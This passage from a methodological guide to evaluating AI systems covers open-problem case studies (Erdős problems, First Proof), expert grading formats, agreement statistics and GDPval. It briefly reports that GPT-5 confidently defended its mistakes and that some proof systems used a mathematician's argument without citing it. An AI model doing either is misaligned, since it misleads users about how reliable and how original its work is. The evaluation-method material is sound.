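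The evaluator should write the prompt in advance, use it for every case and publish it. In the GPT-5 collection, Lupsasca got the right answer to a question about black holes by first asking the model a simpler question. This is a legitimate way to use a model, but he added the warm-up after seeing the first attempt fail, so the result should be counted separately from a success on the original prompt. An evaluator who wants to allow warm-ups can write them in advance too.

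Web access can change what a case measures. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave seven agents 40 mathematical problems that had stayed open into 2026 and have since been solved. No agent solved more than seven without the web, but agents with live web access solved up to 27, nearly always after fetching the published solution. The higher figure is useful to someone who only wants correct answers, but it would mislead someone assessing how well the agents reason.

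**Attempts and budget.** Enough attempts can produce a success even when the success rate is low, so both the number of attempts and the spending need limits. Even a clear spending limit can be enforced incorrectly. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave several models $300 per problem. OpenAI had not yet published prices for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, so they metered its spending at an older model's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that reached the limit had cost $545 to $572. They recalculated every cost from the logs and excluded one solution that had cost $405. However, the model was shown about $140 left in its budget when it had already spent the full $300, and it might have worked differently with the correct figure.

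The simplest rule on human help is to allow none. If people may help, the evaluator needs a complete transcript, because without one, nobody can work out later how much they contributed. In February 2026, the First Proof project invited anyone to try AI systems on ten unpublished research problems. Scientific American reported that several entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues checked by mathematicians, though the rules disallowed human mathematical input. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could then judge "how much is human and how much is AI".

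Evaluators easily forget to make rules for technical failures. When First Proof tested four systems in June, one of them, ProofCouncil, returned nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's service kept timing out. The organisers got another system's answer to the same problem on a separate retry. A third team reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of its system's calls. Organisers could count such a run as a failure, treat it as missing data or repeat the test, and they should choose before they know which system will benefit.

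**Reporting failures.** A promise to report failures means little unless readers can check it. Before the run, the evaluator should publish a dated list of the cases, or deposit it with someone independent if the cases must stay secret. The evaluator should then report a result for every case on the list, including any the team abandoned.

### Three ways to choose open mathematical problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on the website erdosproblems.com. The unsolved ones make attractive case studies because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has written. Since late 2025, three teams have used them in very different ways.

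The GPT-5 science cases of November 2025 include two sections on Erdős problems, one in a chapter on literature search and the other in a chapter on new results. This separation is helpful because finding a forgotten paper and proving a theorem are different abilities. The collection contains four new mathematical results, which the human authors checked. Bubeck and colleagues set out to document cases in which GPT-5 had contributed to scientific progress, and half of the 14 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation. They reported the model's faults, including confident mistakes that it then defended, and warned that small changes in a prompt could make results hard to reproduce.

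The collection doesn't list everything the contributors tried. Bubeck says he tried only one paper, but that covers only his own case. A dozen successes could come from 15 attempts or from 1,500. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions of this kind "a numerator without a denominator". The collection therefore supports the claim that GPT-5 could do these things at least once, with the amount of help described. It also suggests possible causes of success to test, such as the warm-up question. It doesn't provide enough information to estimate a success rate or compare GPT-5 with another model.

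For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (early 2026), Tony Feng and colleagues ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. An AI check narrowed down the answers, and human experts judged those that remained. The team classed 13 problems as addressed. Five had solutions that seemed new, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature.

Dividing 13 by 700 gives a misleading success rate of 1.9 per cent, because neither number is the right count. For eight of the 13 problems, the useful discovery was that someone had already solved them. This helps Bloom correct his website, but it isn't evidence that Gemini can solve open problems. That leaves five, and the number will fall if somebody finds an earlier proof of one of them.

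The same eight problems show that the label "open" was unreliable. It meant that the website had no record of a solution, and other problems among the 700 may also have solutions in forgotten papers. The team disclosed every problem it tried, but nobody knows how many were really open, so the rate of solving open problems can't be calculated. If the automatic check rejected a correct proof, no expert read that proof and the problem was counted as unsolved. The fraction solved therefore depends on how well AI recognises a correct proof as well as on how well Gemini finds one.

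The 700 problems are also not a fair sample of a defined range of mathematics. Bloom has criticised the use of his list as a benchmark because the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort people have already put into them. Many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. If he added a hundred easy, forgotten questions to the website, the percentage solved would rise without any change in the model.

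Solved problems can also be hard to count. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier run in which Tsoukalas and colleagues tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved. The other three involved a part or a variant of the original question, or needed someone to decide what the question meant.

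The figure of 13 in 700 is the yield of the search, so someone planning a similar search of a neglected list can expect to correct or settle a small percentage of the entries. The results are also fairly good evidence that Gemini can produce a new proof at least once, provided that the five proofs are correct and nobody finds earlier ones.

FrontierMath Erdős, from September 2026, solves much of the counting problem by fixing the list first. Bloom went through 652 open problems and picked the ones that he found most interesting and that seemed most difficult. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. This produced 68 conjectures from 65 problems. The team took formal statements of 50 conjectures from an open-source library maintained by Google DeepMind and produced the other 18 itself. The statements are in Lean, a language that lets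 a program check every step of a proof, and models had to prove or disprove each one. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems (3 per cent), for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In Flyvbjerg's terms, these are cases in which success is unlikely, so the two successes are strong evidence that an AI system can solve significant open problems without human help. The 66 failures are much weaker evidence of inability, because a model might find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library.

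The 3 per cent is a real success rate because it is calculated over every conjecture on the list, but it applies only to this list, budget and software. Bloom says the choice was personal and leans towards topics he and Erdős liked. For example, seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Three conjectures are competing answers to one question about colouring the plane. One new idea could therefore resolve several conjectures at once, so the list provides fewer than 68 independent tests.

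Adamczewski and Bloom also ran many extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, and kept them out of the score. Across all attempts, the model resolved five conjectures at least once, or 7 per cent of the list, at a computing cost of more than $220,000. It resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but needed several attempts for each of the remaining three. It made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures without success. These results are informative about GPT-6 Astra, but including them in the score would have made the comparison unfair, since each of the other models had only one attempt per conjecture. Even the main run gives little evidence for a ranking, since GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and the other four models resolved none. The repeated successes make it unlikely that GPT-6 Astra was simply lucky on those two conjectures, but the other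 four models can't be ranked against one another.

| | Who chose the problems | What readers can count | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 science cases | The contributors, who looked for cases where the model had helped | Reported successes and some failures, but not all attempts | The model can do this at least once |
| Gemini screening | Nobody; the team took problems listed as open on the website | Problems settled or found in the literature, out of 700 entries | The model can do this at least once |
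| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom, before the run | Conjectures resolved, out of 68, with one attempt at $300 each | At least once; a rate for this list; a tentative comparison of models |

None of these designs gives a success rate for open problems in general, which would require a random sample. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) takes that approach with conjectures from recent research papers. A random sample will include many dull or easy conjectures, so it is better for estimating how often a model can help with everyday research, while Bloom's list is better for testing whether AI can solve problems that mathematicians already care about.

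### First Proof over three batches

First Proof shows how a protocol can develop from an informal trial into something close to a formal exam. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not published solutions to, so every problem has a known answer that no model can look up. The organisers have released three batches of ten problems, changing the rules each time.

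| | First batch (February 2026) | Second batch (June 2026) | Third batch (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the human proof | About 5 pages or less | At most 8 pages | At most 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Anyone who wanted to | The organisers | The organisers |
| Systems | No restriction | GPT-5.5 Pro and three academic systems | GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Siege, ProofCouncil, MerLean and Humanize |
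| Grading | Informal online discussion | 30 referees, four grades | 30 referees, separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |
| Result | No official scores | 7 problems passed by at least one system | 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 problems correct |

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how eleven mathematicians chose the first batch of questions. They tried about 20 on models from Google and OpenAI and selected ten. They published the questions, kept the answers encrypted until 13 February and invited everyone to experiment. They did not call the set a benchmark because it had too few questions and no grading scheme. Only an expert could judge the answers, since a correct proof might not resemble the mathematicians' own.

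OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten problems and says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The organisers did not grade the entries or verify how much human help each had received, so no system received a score for the first batch.

**The second batch** dealt with these problems. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human input after the start. They accepted only publicly available models and harnesses, which are programs that call such models many times to plan, write and check an answer. They wanted to inform mathematicians about tools they could use, and to publish all the code and logs. The four systems were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on its own, with one fixed prompt, and three harnesses, one from ProofCouncil's team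 at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one from UCLA and one from Princeton.

The contributors to First Proof agreed not to discuss their problems with an AI system, except through a service that kept no data, and not to work for AI companies from March to September. Each also wrote an advance statement of what was new in the proof and how hard the problem was. Richard Schwartz's statement shows why this is useful. He had solved a famous problem several years earlier about how short a paper Möbius strip can be for its width. He changed the setting so that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate its argument to the new setting. He expected a good graduate student who knew his paper to do this fairly quickly, and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own.

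Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. Two of them did not cite his paper, even though they used his labels. Without the statement, a reader might have thought that the three systems had independently discovered a proof that took Schwartz about four years. The result is instead evidence of a narrower but still impressive ability to recognise a relevant argument and adapt it to a new setting.

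Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written each one. Every submission had two or three referees, who could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions, ask for major revisions or reject it. The first two grades counted as passes. When a proof contained an error, referees were to ask for minor rather than major revisions only if a mathematician in the field could certainly fix it and nobody would need to check the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however badly it was written.

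Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed. The best submissions on two others needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on Larry Guth's geometry problem. One solution to a problem about random processes impressed the referees with an approach that differed from the contributors'. The referees also noticed that the systems often wrote out routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest ones only briefly, a weakness they could not have found by counting correct answers.

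Seven is the number of problems that at least one of the four systems passed, so adding more systems can raise it but not lower it. It is not a score of 70 per cent for AI in general or for any one model. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper by that system's developers, counts six passes for ProofCouncil, at about $350 per problem, and four for GPT-5.5 Pro on the nine problems it analyses, at about $12 per problem. ProofCouncil used GPT-5.5 Pro as its main model, so much of its advantage probably came from extra computing and checking.

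The choice of problems may have affected the comparison too. Contributors first tried their candidate problems on several models, and none of those models solved any of the ten that the organisers eventually chose. One of them was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that Princeton's harness ran on. Nobody tried GPT-5.5 Pro, because OpenAI didn't offer it with a guarantee that no data would be kept. The problems could therefore have been harder for the Princeton system than for its rivals, although weaker versions of GPT-5.5 had also failed them.

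**The third batch** kept most of this design but changed the scoring. In the second batch, a correct proof with missing citations and a proof with a small mathematical error could both receive minor revisions. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). The organisers also let referees give negative scores, so that systems would withhold an answer instead of submitting a wrong one.

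*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), whose developers later tried their own system on the same problems, reports that correctness is scored from −1 to 1, with at least 0.5 counting as correct and 0 given for declining a problem. Suppose a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1. If a proof has probability *p* of being correct, the expected score from submitting it is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so a system should submit only if *p* is above one half. Siege, Anthropic's harness, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. The count of correct solutions doesn't reflect this caution, because declined problems and wrong proofs both add nothing to it. Anyone who would have to check the proofs should also look at the average score or the share of submitted proofs that were correct.

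ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports total costs of $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra. ProofCouncil and MerLean both used GPT-6 Astra together with other models, but ProofCouncil did better than GPT-6 Astra alone and MerLean did worse. A result therefore reflects the whole system, and comparing models requires holding the harness constant.

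Citations remained a weakness. Referees considered them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The writing was also poor, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. That would make June's totals seven and five, each one more than ProofCouncil's developers counted, so the size of the improvement depends on whose count is used. The problems, the scoring and the models inside ProofCouncil had also changed, so the two batches should not be pooled or treated as points on one scale. An improvement is still the most likely explanation, especially as the organisers now allowed longer proofs and the systems cost much less to run. Running June's systems on October's problems would have given a cleaner comparison.

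The organisers' other main conclusion, that open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are far behind, is based on only one system. That system, Humanize, used the model Kimi K3, and all its submissions contained major errors. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. This is good evidence that this combination of model and harness is weak, but with only one entrant, nobody can tell how much of the failure came from Kimi K3. The organisers plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

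## Grading by experts

First Proof's scores come from 30 mathematicians who read the proofs, and other mathematicians might have scored some of them differently. Suppose the hospital asks three models to write a treatment plan for each of its five patients. The grades for those 15 plans will also depend partly on which specialists give them and how the hospital asks the specialists to record their judgements.

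### Recruiting graders and running the grading

A grader's expertise has to match the subject closely. A heart specialist can check most of a plan for heart failure but may miss an interaction between two HIV drugs. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes how OpenAI recruited graders from 44 occupations for a test of models on professional work. Applicants needed at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation. OpenAI screened them with an interview and a questionnaire about the work, and about one in ten passed.

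The evaluator should remove the models' names from the answers, though a model's style can still identify it. The GDPval team cleaned the file names, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The team didn't edit the text because that would have changed the work being graded.

A poor design can also reveal to graders which answers a model wrote. Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, gave five certified advocates three pairs of scripts each from the exam that lawyers must pass to file cases in India's Supreme Court. One script in each pair came from the top candidate of 2023 and the other from one of three models. Some of the models' answers opened with phrases like "As an aspiring Advocate on Record". The same human script appeared in all three pairs, so an advocate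 who remembered it could work out which one was human. Four of the five gave it the same marks each time, which suggests that they recognised it or marked it only once.

The hospital can reduce such leaks by copying every plan into the same template. This is fair because its doctors would read the plans in the hospital's own software anyway. At the end, the hospital can ask the specialists to guess which model wrote each plan. If they are right much more than a third of the time, the blinding has failed.

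Each specialist should see the plans in a different random order, because a mediocre plan looks better after a terrible one. Before the real grading, they should all grade the same few practice plans and compare the results. If one specialist takes off a single point for a dose that ignores the patient's failing kidneys and another fails the whole plan, the team needs to agree on a rule and write it into the rubric.

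At least two specialists should then grade every plan independently. Where their grades differ, they can discuss the plan, and if they still disagree, a third specialist can decide the grade. The hospital should keep the original grades and calculate agreement from those, because agreement after the discussion will be close to perfect even if the rubric was vague.

Written comments take time but are often the most useful result. GDPval's graders had to justify every choice, and the team used a model to sort their reasons. Models lost most often because they failed to follow instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a requested file or document in about 8 per cent of samples and GPT-5 in about 1 per cent. A developer can act on this finding more easily than on a difference in overall scores.

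### Four grading formats

An **overall mark** is the quickest format, and it lets the grader take unforeseen faults into account. But it doesn't record the reason for the mark, which was the problem with "minor revisions" in First Proof's second batch.

**Marks by dimension** record each strength and weakness separately, but someone has to choose how to weight them before they can be used to rank answers. Suppose the hospital gives 0 to 2 points each for safety, completeness, clarity and evidence. A plan with a lethal dose could get 0 for safety and full marks for everything else, a total of 6 out of 8. A safe but sketchy plan with 2 for safety and 1 for each of the others would get only 5. The hospital therefore needs a rule that a dangerous error fails the plan, whatever its other marks.

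Scoring by separate dimensions does not make graders equally strict. The Indian advocates used a rubric with five dimensions, but their totals for the same human-written script on the practice and procedure paper ranged from 69 to 98.

With a **checklist**, the grader only has to decide whether each listed point is present. For the patient on simvastatin, the list might include avoiding clarithromycin and adjusting doses for her kidneys. Graders usually agree more easily on these points than on a mark for quality. However, a plan can satisfy every item and still add a harmful drug that the list doesn't mention. A good idea that the checklist's writers missed also gets no credit.

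Asking graders to **choose between two answers** avoids the problem that some graders are stricter than others, since a strict grader is strict with both. The five advocates' marks varied widely, but all five gave the human script a higher total than any of the three models' scripts. The gap between the human script and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, ranged from 9 to 50 marks.

Pairwise comparison doesn't hold answers to an absolute standard, so the better of two dangerous plans still wins. To address this, GDPval had other experts rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. About 3 per cent of the ratings were "catastrophic", about 26 per cent were "bad", and roughly half were "acceptable but subpar". In the remaining 23 per cent, the new expert preferred the model's work. Comparing every pair also becomes expensive, since *n* answers make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs,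 or 45 for ten models. Comparing each model's answer with one reference answer would take only ten comparisons.

The hospital would do best to combine formats for its 15 plans. Each specialist could score a plan on each dimension, say whether it is safe to use, and write a comment.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two specialists each pass or fail 100 answers. They both pass 70, both fail 10 and split on the other 20, so their raw agreement is 80 per cent. If the splits go equally in both directions, each specialist passes 80 answers. Two people who passed 80 per cent of answers at random would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so they would agree 68 per cent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, the same formula that Pacchiardi and colleagues used for their classifiers, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieved:

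κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of good and bad answers. In each row of this table, the graders disagreed on 20 answers, ten in each direction.

| Both pass | Both fail | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70 | 10 | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |
| 78 | 2 | 80% | 79% | 0.05 |

Careful graders could have produced the bottom row, because when nearly all the answers are good, there are few clear failures for graders to agree on. An evaluator should therefore publish the counts along with kappa. The counts also show how often a second specialist fails an answer that the first one failed, which matters more to the hospital. In the middle row, this happened only half the time.

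The direction of the disagreements also matters. If the first specialist passed all 20 disputed answers and the second failed them all, kappa would rise slightly, to 0.41, although the second would be stricter. A consistent difference in strictness is easier to fix than scattered disagreement, because the two specialists can agree on a standard for passing.

Cohen's kappa is for two graders who have both graded everything. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, allows for missing grades, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. It is

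α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between grades of the same answer and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between grades drawn at random from all of them. In the example with 70 shared passes, there are 200 grades, of which 160 are passes and 40 are fails. Two grades drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 160 × 40 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.322, and the specialists differed on 0.20 of the answers, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.322 ≈ 0.38, almost the same as kappa.

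When a scale has more than two grades, Krippendorff's alpha can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, the evaluator can define disagreement as the squared difference between two grades, so that a 0 against a 2 counts four times as much as a 1 against a 2. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the measure, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. These thresholds are conventions, and many sets of grades for long answers fall below them.

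Both measures are imprecise for small sets. If the two specialists agree on passing 10 of the hospital's 15 plans, agree on failing 2 and disagree on 3, kappa is 0.44, but one changed verdict could raise it to 0.58. A high value also doesn't prove that the graders are right, since two pharmacologists who trained together may share an outdated belief.

### Twelve physicists and six systems

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI systems could answer a student's questions about high-temperature superconductivity as well as a panel of experts would. The study covers cuprates, copper compounds that conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures up to about −140 °C, whereas older superconductors must be much colder. Physicists have published thousands of papers about cuprates since 1986 and still disagree about why they superconduct,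 so a simple answer key would be little use for many of the questions.

A panel of 12 experts wrote 67 questions with answers and recommended 15 review articles. The research team collected the papers those articles cite, added 28 newer ones, and kept the 1,726 that a language model classified as experimental. Two of the six systems answered from this library. One was NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about user-supplied documents, and the other was a custom system the team built to return figures as well as text. The remaining four, ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5, could search the web.

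The team collected the answers in December 2024 and sent them to the experts without the systems' names. The experts gave 2 for good, 1 for OK and 0 for bad on these dimensions:

- balanced perspective, meaning that the answer reports competing views where physicists disagree
- factual comprehensiveness
- succinctness
- support from evidence
- relevance of images, for Perplexity and the custom system only.

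Nine experts graded the text, each taking some of the questions, and two graded the images. They could also add comments. The analysis included an expert's grades for a question and dimension only if that expert had graded all six systems on it, so no system could gain from having a more lenient grader.

NotebookLM came first for balance, comprehensiveness and evidence. *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), a summary by two of the study's authors, ranks the custom system second overall and places Gemini in the top three for balance and comprehensiveness. The custom system also beat Perplexity on images. Guo and colleagues describe NotebookLM as marginally more succinct than the web-based systems, but Venugopalan and Kim call it the least succinct of all six. Venugopalan and Kim's account seems more likely, since NotebookLM's sample answers are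 very long.

Guo and colleagues' main conclusion is that answering from a selected library improves quality, but their results support this better for NotebookLM than for the custom system. They report p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if two systems were equally good. For comprehensiveness, the custom system's p-values against the four web-based systems range from 0.14 to 0.62, so the grades don't show a clear difference. For use of evidence, NotebookLM's lead over the custom system (p ≈ 0.0000002) was much clearer than its lead over ChatGPT, Perplexity or Gemini (p between 0.01 and 0.04). Since the same experts graded all six systems on the same questions, the custom system probably did worse on this criterion than ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini.

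NotebookLM's advantage may come from its prompt as well as its library. The team instructed it to summarise the major points of view, prefer experimental sources and write for a reader with a doctorate in physics, all of which suit the rubric. To isolate the effect of the library, the team would have had to give the web-based systems the same instructions. The blinding was also imperfect, since NotebookLM's sample answers mention "the provided sources".

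The experts' comments are more informative than the ranking. They were surprised by how competent the systems were, and found that all six gave satisfactory answers to a question about the chemical composition at which one cuprate's electronic structure changes. They also named recurring faults:

- **Matching words instead of ideas.** Asked for evidence of a quantum critical point (a change of phase at absolute zero), the systems missed relevant papers that didn't use the term, even when those papers were in the library. The experts expected ten kinds of evidence, and the best answers covered only a few.
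- **Ignoring dates.** NotebookLM cited early evidence for a theory about some cuprates without mentioning later papers in the library that had overturned it.
- **Poor sources.** Some citations had nothing to do with cuprates, and the web-based systems often relied on informal articles or presented speculation as accepted fact.
- **Weak use of figures.** Asked how large the magnetic vortices in these materials are, neither system that could show images found the well-known picture from which a physicist can read off the size. The custom system chose images mainly by their captions.

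A grid of short-answer questions could have detected the factual errors, but it would hardly have shown that the systems missed the connections between experiments.

Guo and colleagues report no measure of agreement between the experts, so readers can't tell how much the scores depended on who graded which question. Krippendorff's alpha would have suited the data wherever two experts had graded the same answer. The authors acknowledge that the evaluation "is not up to date", since it tested systems from late 2024. By the time the paper appeared in November 2025, some of the panel had noticed better text from newer versions, though the authors' impression was that models still failed to retrieve figures. The ranking is now two years old and shouldn't guide anyone's choice of a system, but the questions and rubric could still be used to test current ones.

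### Comparing models with professionals

In GDPval, graders choose between two pieces of work instead of giving marks. It has 1,320 tasks based on real work, of which OpenAI has published 220. One task, shown on the 2026 poster *GDPval* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, is to write an illustrated guide to taking reservations at a private golf club in Hawaii. A professional in the relevant occupation also did each task, taking about seven hours on average.

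Graders from the same occupation saw the request with the model's and the professional's work, both unlabelled, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Seven models each attempted all 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of its comparisons.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave a pair of graders 1 point if they reached the same verdict, half a point if only one of them called a tie, and 0 if they chose opposite sides. Human graders averaged 70.8 per cent agreement with each other, and an experimental model judge reached 65.7 per cent agreement with the humans.

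Neither figure is corrected for chance. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha less suitable because the verdicts are ordered, with a tie ranking between a win and a loss. This reason isn't convincing, because alpha can handle ordered grades. With their own scoring, the observed disagreement is 29.2 per cent. The disagreement expected by chance is highest, at about 50 per cent, when half the verdicts are wins and half are losses, so alpha would be at most 1 − 0.292/0.5 ≈ 0.42.

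Graders agreed most about the weakest models, which chance may also partly explain. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that weak work is easier to tell from a professional's. But if two graders each preferred a weak model's work to the professional's one time in eight, at random and without ties, they would agree 78 per cent of the time.

A low alpha means that one grader's verdict on one piece of work is weak evidence. When experts took a second look at GPT-5's losses, for example, they preferred the model's work 23 per cent of the time. Adding that 23 per cent to GPT-5's wins would be a mistake, because a second look at its wins would have reversed some of those too. The overall percentage can still be useful, because random differences between graders tend to cancel out over 1,980 comparisons.

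Scores have risen quickly since. The poster gives about 74 per cent wins or ties for the top model. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI did not state in the announcement who graded the work, so these scores may not be comparable with the original ones. They also include ties, so GPT-5.5 did not necessarily beat professionals 84.9 per cent of the time.

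Developers now seem to be reporting a different measure. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) gives Elo ratings on a version called GDPval-AA v2 instead of a win-or-tie figure. Elo ratings, also used in chess, rank competitors by their results against one another. In that table, Claude Fable 5 had 1,760 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, ten points ahead of the model in third place. By the usual Elo formula, a ten-point lead corresponds to winning about 51 per cent of contests. Elo ratings are useful for ranking models, but they don't directly measure how often a model's work is as good as a professional's.

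### Bias and real disagreement

Experts can be swayed by good presentation. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. A new prompt that was mostly about checking the layout of files and some changes to the software around the model raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. Appearance is part of the job when making slides for a client, but to support a claim about reasoning, graders should mark presentation separately or see every answer in the same plain format.

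Length can raise or lower an answer's grade. A long answer has more chances to satisfy a checklist or mention every point of view, and a confident, fluent one may hide a gap. But the Indian advocates called padded answers "slop" and took marks off. They also expected the short, numbered points customary in their profession, where the models wrote long paragraphs. The hospital can set a word limit and tell its graders whether to accept a plan that follows another country's guidelines.

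Some graders also have an interest in the outcome. The superconductivity experts were co-authors of the study, and they had recommended the review articles behind the library that two of the systems used. Both systems came from Google, where several other authors worked. Hiding the systems' names gave some protection, but an expert may still favour an answer that cites familiar papers. In GDPval, none of the authors graded, and the graders' pay did not depend on the results. OpenAI ran the test, but a competitor's model came first, so a strong bias towards OpenAI is unlikely.

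Experts may still disagree after an evaluator has removed slips and differences in strictness. One pharmacologist might want to pause the 81-year-old woman's blood thinner during the antibiotic course, while another would continue it at a lower dose with extra blood tests. If both can still defend their choice after reading the other's comments, the hospital should accept either plan and report the disagreement, because having a third expert break the tie would hide useful information.

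The superconductivity study handled such disagreements with a "balanced perspective" dimension, which rewarded answers that reported both sides. This works for open questions but can encourage a system to present a discredited theory as still credible. The experts found that NotebookLM sometimes offered too many viewpoints.

Publishing each grader's marks lets readers judge the disagreement. Juvekar and colleagues call Gemini's result on the exam paper about leading cases "a statistical tie" with the human, but in their table only one advocate gave the two scripts equal marks, and the other four put the human 12 to 18 marks ahead. "Tie" is a much better description of the ethics paper result, where three advocates preferred Gemini's script and two preferred the human's.

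### What expert grading costs

GDPval graders took 109 minutes on average to judge a task for the first time, worth $86 at median wages, while doing the task took 404 minutes, worth $361. At that rate, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would cost about $170,000, although graders were probably faster when they saw a task again. If the hospital's two specialists each need an hour per plan, grading the 15 plans will take 30 hours in total, plus the training. Each new model will take another ten hours, whereas a computer can score its answers to the 600 questions almost for free.

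The same cost arises when a model's work is put to use. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who asks a model for a piece of work, reviews it, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the professional needs for the task, and *w* the share of cases in which the model's work is good enough, for which they use its win rate. Since *M* is small, this saves time only if *w* is greater than *R*/*H* = 109/404, or about 27 per cent. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as a professional, but with a win rate of 39 per cent, this way of working was only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5 per cent of the time, it was slower than doing without the model. The estimate is somewhat harsh on the models, because much of the work that lost was still acceptable,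 but it leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

An evaluator with little money can have fewer plans graded twice before cutting the number of cases. One specialist could grade every plan, and a second could grade a random third of them plus every plan that the first considered unsafe or was unsure about. The evaluator should calculate agreement only from the random third, because the other plans graded twice were chosen for being difficult or bad. A model judge can do some of the grading once the evaluator has checked its grades against the specialists'.

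## Grading by users and others affected

The hospital's two pharmacologists can tell whether a treatment plan for the 81-year-old woman is correct, but not whether she will understand it or whether one nurse can carry it out on a busy night shift. To find that out, the hospital has to ask its stakeholders, who include the patient, the relative who sorts her tablets, the ward nurses and the family doctor who takes over when she goes home. For a model that answers questions about welfare benefits, the stakeholders would be the claimants, the front-line staff and the officials responsible for the service. Members of the public are also stakeholders if the answers could affect them, as advice on vaccination does.

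### What stakeholders can judge

Stakeholders know things about their own situation that an outside expert has to guess, such as which words they understand, what they can afford and what their family would accept. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from work on health chatbots in India. A woman wants to change gynaecologists without making it awkward, because her current one tells her mother everything. Any gynaecologist could check the medical content of a reply, but another woman in the same position is a better judge of whether the advice would work.

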